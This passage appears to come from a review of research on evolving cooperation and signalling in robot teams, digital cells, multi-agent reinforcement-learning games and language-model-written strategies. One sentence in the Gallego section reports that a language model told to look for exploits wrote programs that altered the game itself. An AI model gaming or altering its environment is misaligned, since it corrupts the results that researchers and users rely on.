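Teams of robots with different genomes did better in the first task because more genomes were tested. A population of 1,000 robots contains 1,000 different genomes if the teams are heterogeneous, but only 100 if they are homogeneous. The advantage disappeared when Waibel and colleagues equalised the number of genomes and the number of tests per genome.

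In the other two tasks, the same correction did not close the gap. The researchers then also changed the reward, so that each large token gave 5 points to each of the two robots that pushed it and nothing to the rest. With this reward, heterogeneous teams did much better under individual selection than under team selection, but they still performed worse than homogeneous teams. Waibel and colleagues suggest that coordination was harder in heterogeneous teams because each robot had to work with nine different partners, and these partners changed every generation.

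A further experiment isolated the effect of the reward. Heterogeneous teams under individual selection first evolved in the mixed task for 300 generations, with a large token earning 5 points for each robot that pushed it. They evolved to collect mostly large tokens. The reward then changed to 1 point for every teammate. A large token was still worth 10 points to the team, but the robots that pushed it no longer earned more than the others. By generation 500, the teams were collecting mostly small tokens, and the team score had fallen significantly. The robots still pushed some large tokens because their simple networks could not reliably distinguish the two sizes.

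The robots' average score fell because selection among individuals depends only on how each robot does relative to its competitors. Rewarding the robots that push is one remedy for this free-riding, and difference evaluations are another. Neither is needed when the robots share a genome, because a free-rider's copies lose whatever it fails to contribute.

Waibel and colleagues recommend homogeneous teams as the safe choice only for tasks without specialised roles, and they tested no other kind. Identical robots did very badly in Yong and Miikkulainen's predator task, where one had to block while the others chased.

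### A test of Hamilton's rule

Between clones and strangers there are intermediate cases. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that an altruistic behaviour spreads if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipients, and *r* is their relatedness, meaning how much more alike they are genetically than random members of the population. In the example above, *c* is 2 and *b* is 9, so helping should spread when *r* exceeds 2/9.

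Biologists can rarely measure *b* and *c* in animals, but in a simulation the experimenter sets them. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) put eight simulated robots in an arena with eight food items. A robot that pushed an item to the wall could keep it and earn *c*, or share it. If it shared, it earned nothing and the other seven robots divided *b* equally. One output of its neural network determined which it did, so the tendency to share could evolve along with foraging skill.

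The experimenters set relatedness by building groups from clones. Groups of eight different robots had *r* = 0, and groups of eight copies had *r* = 1. The three intermediate levels came from groups with copies in the proportions 3:3:2, 6:1:1 and 7:1. For the 3:3:2 groups, the chance that a robot and a random groupmate are copies is

(3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(8 × 7) = 0.25.

The same calculation gives 0.54 for 6:1:1, which the experimenters treated as approximately 0.5, and 0.75 for 7:1.

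If an item is worth 1 point when kept and 4 when shared, *c*/*b* is 0.25, and each groupmate receives 4/7 of a point from a shared item. In a 3:3:2 group, a robot in a trio has two groupmates that are copies of it, and together they receive 8/7 of a point when it shares. A robot in the pair has one copy, which receives 4/7. Six of the eight robots are in trios, so a shared item gives the sharer's copies exactly 1 point on average, the same as the sharer would get by keeping it. Sharing should therefore be neutral in this group and favored in the more closely related groups.

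The experiment tested all 25 combinations of the five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit. The lowest ratio was 0.01, and the others matched the four positive levels of relatedness. For each combination, 20 populations of 200 groups evolved for 500 generations. In every case, sharing became common when *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare when *r* was smaller. At a ratio of 0.01, even groups with a relatedness of 0.25 shared nearly everything, while unrelated robots shared almost nothing.

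Exactly at the threshold, sharing followed the pattern that neutral drift produces. The average level stayed close to its starting value of one half, and the populations differed from one another far more than on either side of the threshold, with a standardised variance of 0.204 compared with less than 0.02.

The result is more than a check of the rule's arithmetic, because the robots violated several assumptions behind its usual derivations. Theorists often assume that mutations have small, independent effects. In two of the treatments, a typical mutation changed foraging performance by more than a quarter in over 40 per cent of the robots tested, and in nearly 60 per cent of cases its effect depended on another mutation. The experiment did preserve the important assumption that the benefit of a shared item doesn't depend on what other robots do. The large tokens of 2009 violate this assumption,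 because one robot's effort achieves nothing without a second robot.

### Signals that help and signals that mislead

Sharing information can also harm the individual that shares it. In Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, colonies of ten robots searched a three-metre arena containing food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others to it could lose its own place.

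The experiment used colonies of clones and colonies of unrelated robots. The algorithm selected either the best 20 per cent of individuals or all the robots in the best 20 per cent of colonies. Each of the four combinations had 20 populations, which evolved for 500 generations. Control populations evolved with the blue lights disabled.

In three of the four combinations, colonies with working lights performed better than the controls. Among clones selected by colony, 12 populations evolved to signal near the food and approach blue light. The other eight signalled near the poison, and in seven of these the robots avoided blue light. Signalling near food was more effective (average performance 260 against 197), but none of these populations switched strategy in the last 200 generations. They were stuck in the same way as the crate robots that both push from the right, because a robot that changed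 only its signal would mislead its colony, and one that changed only its response would misread the others.

Unrelated robots under individual selection did worse with lights than without them. They tended to switch on the light when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations robots still approached the light. Floreano and colleagues plausibly suggest that this attraction evolved early, when robots flashed at random and their gathering at the food produced more blue light there. Robots that approached the light therefore found food faster. Once most robots approached it, a robot could reduce the crowding at the food by flashing elsewhere. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if the signal was losing its value.

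The controller that produced this deception had 30 connections and no hidden neurons. *After 150 years of watching*, a discussion of robots in the study of animal behaviour, concludes that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge in simple systems. Comparisons between species should therefore consider how complex or flexible the deception is, not only whether it occurs.

A robot can also keep rivals away from food by giving them less information. Mitri, Floreano and Keller studied this in 2009. According to Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, selection favoured suppressing information when the robots' interests conflicted. A light near the food attracts competitors, and robots can counter this by hiding information or by misleading them. Floreano and Keller report that altruistic signalling never evolved among unrelated robots under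 individual selection.

The level of selection mattered even among clones in the 2007 experiment. Poison-signalling robots flashed 82 per cent of the time they detected poison if the algorithm had selected colonies, but only 18 per cent if it had selected individuals. This may be because only the top fifth of individuals reproduced, so a genome could succeed if two of its ten copies did extremely well, even if the colony's average was poor. Waibel and colleagues raised the same possibility in 2009, but found no such difference in their token tasks when the best 30 per cent reproduced.

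### Evolution without a central score

In all these experiments, a central program collected the scores and chose the parents. In embodied evolution, a term that Ficici and colleagues coined in 1999, the robots do this themselves while they work. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Each robot runs one active genome, sends copies of it to robots it meets, and stores the genomes it receives in return. When its time or simulated energy runs out, it picks one or more of the stored genomes, mutates or combines them, and starts again with the result.

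The robots may choose among stored genomes by measured performance or at random. Random choice uses no fitness score, but genomes still compete through their ability to spread, which favors roaming whether or not it is useful to the designer. For example, if every robot chooses at random from three received genomes, a genome whose robot roams widely and meets six others will leave two copies in the next generation on average, while one whose robot stays put and meets two others will leave two thirds of a copy.

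This arrangement lets robots keep adapting after deployment, in places that nobody could model beforehand. Bredeche and colleagues cite experiments on surveillance and self-localisation by flying robots in which this approach outperformed other evolutionary methods, especially in speed of convergence. They also note that what benefits an individual may not benefit the population. When nobody sets an objective, the designer can influence whether the two align only through the environment and the rules for exchanging genomes.

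Helping can spread in such a swarm if the robots that receive help often carry the helper's genome. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes this in terms of inclusive fitness, which counts a robot's success in helping its relatives as well as its own survival. Robots can evolve to help others with whom they share information, even when this lowers their own chances of survival. Such helping may be more likely to evolve if robots exchange genomes only at short range and don't travel far afterwards.

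Unrelated partners need some reason other than relatedness to help each other. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* paired simulated robots with either clones of themselves or random partners, in populations of 100. The robots had no memory in these first experiments. After 500 generations, clones helped each other often. In all ten runs with random partners, robots became efficient foragers that rarely helped. They helped less often than they would have by accident, so they were actively avoiding helping.

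Reciprocity takes more evolutionary steps in a robot than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the three-letter code for that game, one mutation can turn ALLC into TFT, because cooperation, defection and knowledge of the partner's last move are built in. A robot has to evolve ways to help, to detect help and to remember it, and each is of little use without the others.

Partner choice could also support cooperation between unrelated robots, as it did between the players in Ashlock and colleagues' experiments. Unlike those players, a robot that leaves or loses a partner has to spend time finding another. Suppose that most robots cooperate and abandon any partner that defects. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector earns 5 in one round and then spends *k* rounds searching for another cooperator, so it averages 5/(1 + *k*) per round. Cooperators that stay together earn 3 per round.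 The defector does better only if *k* is less than 2/3, so slow searches protect cooperators, but they also make it harder for the first few cooperators to find each other.

### Resource sharing among digital cells

Digital organisms take evolution without a score further, because they copy themselves inside a computer. Moreno and Ofria (2021), in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, studied cells that occupy the squares of a grid. Each cell runs a small evolving program, collects a resource, and uses one unit of it to place a daughter on a neighbouring square, replacing any cell already there. The parent can keep the daughter in its group or expel it to found a new one. Cells can recognise members of their group and send them messages or resources.

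The experiment had four versions. In two, medium-sized, round groups collected more resource per cell, and in the other two every cell received the same amount. Groups either had a single level or contained subgroups. In all four versions, cells gave more to members of their group than to unrelated neighbours. This held even for group members that were not their immediate relatives, so the sharing went beyond parents feeding their daughters. Cells inside a group reproduced less than those at its edge, which reduced the destruction of fellow members.

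Sharing may be common without being useful, so Moreno and Ofria tested whether it was useful in one strain by disabling the instruction for it. The original strain won all 20 contests against the altered one and all 20 against a version that could not send messages. In this strain, messages reduced sharing in some places more than in others, and more cells had accumulated enough resource to reproduce. One possible reason is that spreading a resource too evenly leaves every cell with slightly less than it needs to reproduce.

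The system gave cells a reliable way to recognise kin, whereas handshake strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma had to evolve their own. A cell can enter a group only by being born into it, so a stranger cannot get in by imitation, as it can with a handshake. A mutant daughter could still stay in the group and take without giving. The experiments show that cells will use a reliable marker of kinship to direct their help, but because the system supplied the marker, they do not show whether one would evolve.

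### When a signal is worth having

Communication can be hard to evolve even without conflict. In experiments that Montes-Gonzalez published in October 2026, two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots common in teaching and research, had no conflict of interest because they shared a genome and the algorithm selected them on a team score. The score was the average share of time they spent on a feeding zone, and it included no reward for signalling. A robot could detect the zone only by driving over it. It could also emit a one-bit signal, and its partner could sense the signal's direction and strength.

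When the robots also had a compass that pointed to the food, signalling disappeared by generation 90, and the evolved pair spent 93 per cent of the time on the food. Without the compass, three runs in a one-metre arena produced three different strategies. In one, robots signalled almost only while on the food, which Montes-Gonzalez calls a referential signal. In another, they never signalled. In the third, a robot signalled almost constantly while searching and less often on the food, so the signal acted as a beacon marking its position. Three more runs in a 1.5-metre arena produced the same three strategies.

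The table gives the average share of time that the best controller from each run spent on the food. In two of the tests, Montes-Gonzalez blocked the signal or made it appear to come from a random direction.

| Arena | Strategy | Normal signal | Signal blocked | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | food signal | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
| 1 m | no signal | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| 1 m | beacon | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 |
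| 1.5 m | food signal | 0.551 | 0.378 | 0.328 |
| 1.5 m | no signal | 0.387 | 0.389 | 0.387 |
| 1.5 m | beacon | 0.229 | 0.082 | 0.029 |

In the small arena, the three strategies performed about equally well. Pairs that used the food signal relied on its direction, since a false direction was worse than no signal. The beacon pairs' performance collapsed without a signal, but this is harder to interpret because their networks had evolved with an almost constant input, and removing it could disrupt them even if it carried little information.

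In the large arena, robots that signalled food each spent about 15 seconds longer on it per 90-second trial than robots that searched alone. However, each strategy arose in only one run there, so the effect of the strategy can't be separated from the quality of that run. In a second test, controllers evolved in the small arena were moved to the large one. The food-signalling pair lost 5 per cent of its score, the beacon pair 23 per cent and the silent pair 36 per cent. Montes-Gonzalez describes the order as the same in both tests, but only the food signal's lead is consistent. The beacon ranked behind silence in the runs evolved in the large arena and ahead of it when ranked by these losses.

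One run in three used no signal in either arena, so a useful signal doesn't always evolve. Neither sending a signal nor responding to one brings any benefit until a partner does the other, so even robots with identical interests can remain silent.

Montes-Gonzalez also added built-in reflexes for exploring and for avoiding obstacles, in a control system modelled on the basal ganglia, a part of the brain involved in choosing actions. The reflexes lowered the average score from 0.587 to 0.362, even in the version whose priorities could evolve. The avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle when both needed to be on the food, and evolution weakened it in all three runs. The river boats also combined evolved and programmed behaviour, but their programmed rules served a purpose that was not included in the score used for evolution.

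### Physical robots and simulation

Evaluating thousands of controllers for hundreds of generations takes too long on physical robots, so most of this evidence comes from simulation.

| Experiment | Where evolution took place | Use of physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Token foraging (2009) | simulation | researchers transferred evolved controllers |
| Food sharing and Hamilton's rule (2011) | simulation | none; the researchers relied on earlier transfers |
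| Food and poison signals (2007) | simulation | evolved controllers behaved as in simulation |
| Digital cells (2021) | software | not applicable |
| E-puck signals (2026) | simulation | none |

Floreano and Keller state that the physical robots in the token and signalling experiments behaved as they had in simulation. This is a qualitative match and doesn't show how much of the simulated score the physical robots retained. The comparisons between related and unrelated teams over hundreds of generations were not repeated on physical robots.

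Evolution on physical robots is possible on a smaller scale. Nolfi and Floreano's predator-prey experiments included three runs of 25 generations on real robots and ten simulated runs of 100 generations. Strategies cycled in both.

Controllers that have come to depend on quirks of the simulator often perform worse on physical robots. Floreano and Keller list several precautions. Researchers can add noise to the parts of the simulation they trust least, test each controller in several environments, or periodically run controllers on a real robot and use the results to correct the simulation.

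Montes-Gonzalez compared the simulated e-puck with a widely used model in another simulator, Webots. The simulated e-puck's straight-line speed matched almost exactly, but it turned about 4 per cent more slowly. Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than a test on a real e-puck. In an earlier study by Montes-Gonzalez, evolved signalling transferred only partially from a two-dimensional simulation to a three-dimensional one without retraining.

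## Shared-resource games scored for the whole group

The e-puck pairs shared a genome and a team score, so neither robot could gain at the other's expense. Researchers have applied similar arrangements to games that others designed as social dilemmas. In two widely used games, Cleanup and Gathering, agents collect apples on a grid, and each can gain by acting selfishly. Evolution or a language model searches for motives, programs or written rules that raise a score for the whole group. The resulting groups often do very well, but this is evidence of cooperation only if an agent could still have defected.

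### Cleanup and Gathering

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced Gathering, a two-player game. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed time. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hits earn no points, but the attacker can collect all the apples while the other player is gone. In their experiments, agents that learned only from their own points attacked more when apples grew back more slowly or when removal lasted longer.

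The game Cleanup comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Five players share an orchard and a river that slowly fills with waste. Waste slows the growth of apples, and above a certain level none grow. Each game lasts 1,000 steps and starts just past that level, so someone has to clean the river before any apples grow. Cleaning keeps a player away from the orchard, while the apples go to whoever picks them. Players can also fine one another, which takes 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target.

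To check that Cleanup is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues trained groups with different numbers of free-riders, which they created by disabling the cleaning action. If enough others cleaned, a player earned more by staying in the orchard, but a group of only free-riders earned nothing. This result applies to players that choose separately.

### Measuring how well a group does

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, proposed four measures for such games. Let *Rᵢ* be the points that agent *i* earns in a game of *T* steps with *N* agents. Efficiency is the group's total per step:

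*U* = Σᵢ *Rᵢ*/*T*

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

*E* = 1 − Σᵢⱼ|*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*|/(2*N* Σᵢ *Rᵢ*)

Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. It is about 500 if they collect evenly over 1,000 steps, and much lower if they strip the orchard early. Peace is the average number of agents not in time out after a hit. Later work adds the worst-off measure, the lowest *Rᵢ* in the group.

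Three invented groups of ten agents show how these measures can disagree over 1,000 steps of Cleanup, if cleaning costs points.

| Group | Points per agent | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three permanent cleaners | −100 for three, 400 for seven | 2.5 | 0.58 | −100 |
| Everyone takes turns cleaning | 250 for all | 2.5 | 1 | 250 |
| Everyone cleans at every step | −1,000 for all | −10 | 1 | −1,000 |

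Efficiency is the same in the first two groups, although in one of them three agents end up poorer than if they had done nothing. Equality is perfect in the last group because everyone loses the same amount. Equality can also fall below 0 when some agents lose points and the total is small, so its average over several runs can depend on one bad run.

Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can track a group with mixed interests, and their experiment illustrates why. Twelve agents harvested apples that grew back faster when other apples were nearby. At first the agents moved at random and collected many apples. As they learned to harvest faster, they exhausted the orchard and collected less than half as many. They then learned to attack one another, which kept some agents out of the game and gave the apples time to recover. Efficiency returned to slightly above its original level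 while peace declined, so efficiency alone would barely distinguish the fighting group from the peaceful one it had been at the start.

### Evolving what agents find rewarding

Agents do badly in Cleanup when they are rewarded only for the apples they collect themselves. Hughes and colleagues note that giving every agent the group's total reward is not a simple fix, because some agents become lazy, like the idle rover that received the full team score. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) instead uses evolution to shape the agents' intrinsic rewards.

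They trained a population of 50 agents, which played five at a time, on Cleanup and on Harvest, a game much like the one Perolat and colleagues used. Each agent learned from the sum of its own points and an internal reward, which a small neural network, the reward network, computed from what each of the five players had recently collected. The network received a running total for each player that shrank by 2.5 per cent per step, so the influence of an apple halved in about 27 steps. This smoothing let the network compare players whose rewards arrived at different times. Reinforcement learning changed the agents' behaviour, while evolution changed the reward networks more slowly.

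Wang and colleagues varied who had which network and who played with whom.

| Reward network | Players in a game | Group total in Cleanup | Group total in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | random | about 0 | about 400 |
| one per agent, selected on that agent's points | random | no better | moderately better |
| none | cooperators with cooperators | no better | no better |
| one per agent, selected on that agent's points | cooperators with cooperators | high | high |
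| one shared by all five, selected on the group's points | random | high | high |

With separate networks and random partners, a network that makes its agent clean helps four competitors and leaves its own agent less time in the orchard. Selection therefore favours selfish networks, as it favoured non-helpers among unrelated robots selected as individuals. Matching cooperators with each other changes this, but it requires a reliable signal of who cooperates. For this signal, Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how often they had cleaned in the previous game.

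A shared network needs no such signal. If it makes all five players value one another's apples, all five clean more, and the network gets credit for the whole group's gain. Groups with shared networks did as well as agents that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand to dislike unequal rewards. In Cleanup, it was enough for the evolved networks to make agents value other players' rewards. In Harvest, the networks combined two effects of opposite sign, perhaps because agents there also had to keep others from taking too much.

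The network computed its reward from other players' exact points, which agents in most real settings would not know. The error bands in the published curves show variation among agents, not among repeated experiments, so it's unclear how reliably evolution would find such networks again.

### One program rewritten by a language model

More recent work replaces the learning agents with program code. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, March 2026), a language model wrote a single Python function to control all ten agents in a game. The function receives the full state of the game and the controlled agent's number, so agents with the same code can still take different roles. The model revised the function three times per run, each time using its previous code and the results of test games with five random seeds.

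This method iteratively refines a single program in each run, so there is no population of rival programs from which to select parents. The only analogue of mutation is the model's edits to the program.

Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. One gave the model only the average reward per agent. The other added four social measures (efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace), with a definition of each. In both cases Gallego told the model to maximise reward per agent, so the social measures were information, not objectives. The table gives average efficiency over three runs per setting.

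| Game | Model | First draft | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

The social measures made a large difference only in Cleanup, where Gemini's efficiency was 54 per cent higher with them. Gallego attributes this to what he calls feedback aliasing, where two opposite mistakes can produce the same reward. In his version of Cleanup, each shot of the cleaning beam deducts 1 point. In a hypothetical game, a full-time cleaner loses 100 points and a gatherer can pick at most 400 apples. With two cleaners, the river silts up and the apples run out halfway through.

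| Cleaners | Apples picked | Spent on cleaning | Average reward per agent | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 200 | 100 | 0.6 | 250 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 400 | 200 | 0.4 | 500 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 600 | 100 | −0.2 | 500 |

A model given only an average reward of 100 can't determine whether to add or remove cleaners. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning, and low equality suggests too much, because many agents then give up reward to clean while a few gather the apples. Efficiency adds no information because it is the average reward multiplied by a constant. In Gathering, the main task is to stop agents from interfering with each other, and Gallego argues that the reward alone shows whether a revision has done so.

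The programs fit this explanation. With the social measures, the model wrote code that assigned more cleaners as waste increased. With the reward alone, it wrote code in which four particular agents each started cleaning at a different waste level (15, 20, 40 and 45 per cent) and the other six never cleaned.

The size of the effect is less certain, because Gemini's results in Cleanup overlapped, ranging from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the social measures. The definitions of these measures may also have helped by themselves, since they refer to fairness, preserving resources and avoiding aggression. Giving the model the definitions without the values would separate the two effects.

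Wang and colleagues called sustainability meaningless in Cleanup, yet it is central to Gallego's explanation. Different starting conditions probably account for this. In Gallego's version, a simple program that walks to the nearest apple and never cleans still collected about 100 apples per game, on average at step 16, so apples must have been available early in the game. In the original version, a group that never cleans collects nothing, so there is no collection time to average.

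Gallego found no sign of cheating in these runs, but when he told a model to look for exploits, it wrote programs that altered the game itself.

### Optimising for the worst-off agent

Gallego's follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (May 2026), also automated the design of the refinement process. An outer agent, Claude Opus 4.6, edited the instructions, feedback, helper functions and number of revisions. A second language model then used these to write the agents' program. The outer agent kept an edit only if the resulting program scored higher in separate test games. This method is closer to evolution than the March study's, but the population still has only one member.

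The score was either efficiency or the points of the worst-off agent. Gallego also tested GEPA, a published method that uses evolutionary search to improve only the instructions. The table gives averages for Cleanup, with two runs for each combination of model, method and objective.

| Program-writing model | Method | Objective | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
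| Gemini 3.1 Pro | outer agent | efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | outer agent | worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GEPA | worst-off agent | 1.76 | 0.90 | 143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | outer agent | efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | outer agent | worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GEPA | worst-off agent | −0.63 | 0.77 | −147 |

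When the objective was efficiency, the programs made the same agents clean throughout. In the best one, agents 0 and 1 always cleaned, and others joined them in numerical order as waste increased. Efficiency reached 3.25, but the worst-off agent lost 182 points.

Agents took turns cleaning only when the objective was to maximize the worst-off agent's points. The best program added each agent's number to the number of 50-step periods that had passed and took the last digit of the sum. Agents whose digit was 1, 4 or 8 cleaned and the others gathered, so each agent cleaned for 300 of the 1,000 steps. The worst-off agent earned 296 points, close to the group average of 319.

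Three of the four runs with this objective used rotation. In the fourth, all agents cleaned together when waste passed 22 per cent and gathered again once it fell below 8 per cent. None of the four runs that optimised efficiency had an explicit mechanism for fairness. Efficiency does not depend on which agents do the cleaning, so rotation does not improve it and may add a little walking time.

The outer agent wrote the formula for rotation into the program-writing model's instructions, and that model used it. The outer agent's own instructions explained the worst-off objective but didn't mention rotation. The outer agent may have recalled the idea from its training data, since taking turns at an unpleasant job is a familiar human solution, but the objective determined whether it proposed rotation.

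In one of GEPA's runs with Claude, every agent cleaned and none ate. Equality was 1.00, a perfect score, but efficiency was −2.87, a loss of about 287 points per agent. The averages in the table imply that the worst-off agent lost about 300. The worst-off objective ranked this group far below one that did nothing, so the objective was not at fault; GEPA failed to find anything better in that run.

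Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model, failed more completely before the outer agent made any changes. Its ten agents fired the cleaning beam throughout the game and lost 1,000 points each, for an efficiency of −10.0 and an equality of 1.00. After optimisation, its efficiency was 1.71 with the worst-off objective and 0.87 with the efficiency objective. Gallego suggests that fairness objectives may guide weaker models better because they force the search towards organised turn-taking. Each objective had only one run, so chance could also explain the difference.

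In Gathering, optimising efficiency alone brought equality to 0.96 or higher on average, and the worst-off agent earned over 570 points. All four agents had the same task, and the programs divided the orchard into territories. A separate fairness objective was necessary only where some agents had to give up points to do a job for the others.

### Evolving written rules in three populations

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to evolve a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that six language-model agents received as instructions. The agents formed two teams on a small grid and collected wood, stone and gems for two building projects over 40 turns. Each turn, an agent could take one action, such as gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns,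 the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least.

The algorithm kept three populations of ten constitutions. A language model rewrote promising ones, and every five iterations the best fifth of each population migrated to the others. Two simulations determined each constitution's score:

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*)

Here *P* is the share of projects completed, *V* is the share of agents alive at the end, and *C* is the frequency of conflict, all between 0 and 1. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues wrote one constitution that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, and had Claude 4.5 Opus write another. They ran each constitution ten times.

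| Constitution | Projects completed | Survivors | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The four eliminations happen whatever the agents do, so at most two of the six survive. The highest possible score is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6, and the evolved constitution reached 93 per cent of it. Survival contributed 0.1 to each of the three scores. The human-written constitution had already ended conflict, so the whole gain from 0.249 to 0.556 came from productivity, whose contribution rose from 0.149 to 0.456.

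The agents became more productive largely because they almost stopped talking. Under the human-written rules, 62.2 per cent of actions were social, mainly messages, and 24.8 per cent were productive. Under the evolved rules, the figures were 0.9 and 84.1 per cent. Kumar and colleagues argue that agents with precise shared rules can predict one another and don't need to talk. The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that a message takes up a turn the agent could have used to gather or deposit.

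The top rule in the evolved constitution was to deposit useful resources immediately. It appeared late in the search, when the best score rose from 0.517 to 0.577. The score had risen more, from 0.254 to 0.517, when agents started to look for whatever their team lacked most. The score of 0.577 came from only two simulations, and the same constitution averaged 0.556 over ten. A drop like this is common when an algorithm picks the best of many noisy results.

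The comparison with Claude's constitution favours evolution because the prompt described the game in detail but omitted the scoring formula, and Claude had one attempt with no results to learn from. The evidence for using several populations is also weak. Three runs with one population scored 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and two runs with three populations scored 0.577 and 0.530, so the best single-population run slightly outscored one of the three-population runs.

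### Whether an agent could still defect

In the earlier example, ten agents take turns cleaning and each earns 250 points. An agent that never cleaned and only gathered could earn up to 400, as long as the other nine kept the river clean enough. Hughes and colleagues found this temptation to skip cleaning among players that choose separately.

Gallego's agents can't leave the cleaning to others, because all ten run the same program. If that program skips cleaning, nobody cleans, and the one that only walked to the nearest apple had an efficiency of 0.10. Gallego acknowledges that sharing a program turns the dilemma into a problem of coordination and scheduling. Rotation solves that problem well, but the results don't show whether agents would keep rotating if they could choose their own programs.

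In the experiment with written rules, each agent made its own decisions, but all six received the same constitution, so an agent could defect only by disobeying it. Selection acted on the whole society's score. Depositing resources also protected an agent from elimination, so the most important evolved rules mostly required actions that were already in the agents' interest. The real temptation was to rob or attack a rival, and agents had already resisted it under the human-written rules.

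Wang and colleagues kept more of the dilemma by giving agents separate behaviour and having the algorithm copy the behaviour that earned an agent the most points for itself, which favoured free-riders. With random partners, agents cooperated in Cleanup only when all five players had the same reward network, which prevented a selfish network from joining four generous ones and benefiting from their cleaning. When each agent had its own network, cooperation failed unless the researchers matched cooperators with one another.

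The language-model studies have not tested giving one agent its own program or rules and letting these spread according to what that agent earns. Researchers have already used this kind of selection on language-model strategies, choosing them for their own payoff.

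## Language-model strategies competing under selection

Some researchers have language models write many strategies, let the strategies play one another, and copy the ones with the highest individual payoffs. A free-riding strategy can then spread at the others' expense, which can't happen in a group that shares one program.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated populations of agents that used them. Earlier researchers had usually asked for one move at a time. In the new design, the model describes a strategy in ordinary language and translates it into Python. The strategy can then play any number of matches without further calls to the model, and a person can read it before anyone uses it. Later studies have adopted this design.

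Selection among a fixed set of strategies can only change how common each one is, so it cannot produce cooperation if every strategy always defects. An evolutionary search also creates new strategies, usually by having a language model rewrite successful ones. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, for example, mutated strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi over 100 generations in a population of 50 GPT-4o agents. Cooperation persisted in all three languages, though its stability depended on the language and the network. But the model that rewrites the strategies may tend to make them more or less generous, so a change over the generations may come from the rewriting rather than from selection.

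### The Moran process

The 2025 design uses the Moran process, which Knight and colleagues also used to train automata for survival. At each step, one member is chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and a copy of it replaces a random member. This repeats until only one type remains.

Suppose two TFT and two ALLD players each play ten rounds against the other three. Each TFT player earns 30 + 9 + 9 = 48 points, and each ALLD player earns 10 + 14 + 14 = 38. The copied player is TFT with probability 96/172, or 56 per cent, and the removed player is equally likely to be of either type. The number of TFT players therefore rises to three with probability 0.28, falls to one with probability 0.22, and otherwise stays at two. If the number changes, so do the payoffs in the next step.

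With *i* TFT players, the chance of losing one divided by the chance of gaining one is *γᵢ*, ALLD's total divided by TFT's. Here *γ*₁ is 34/27, *γ*₂ is 38/48 and *γ*₃ is 42/69. Starting from two players of each type, the chance that TFT takes over is

(1 + *γ*₁)/(1 + *γ*₁ + *γ*₁*γ*₂ + *γ*₁*γ*₂*γ*₃) = 0.58.

| TFT players at the start | Total per TFT player | Total per ALLD player | Chance that TFT takes over | Chance if payoffs were equal |
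|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 34 | 26% | 25% |
| 2 | 48 | 38 | 58% | 50% |
| 3 | 69 | 42 | 84% | 75% |

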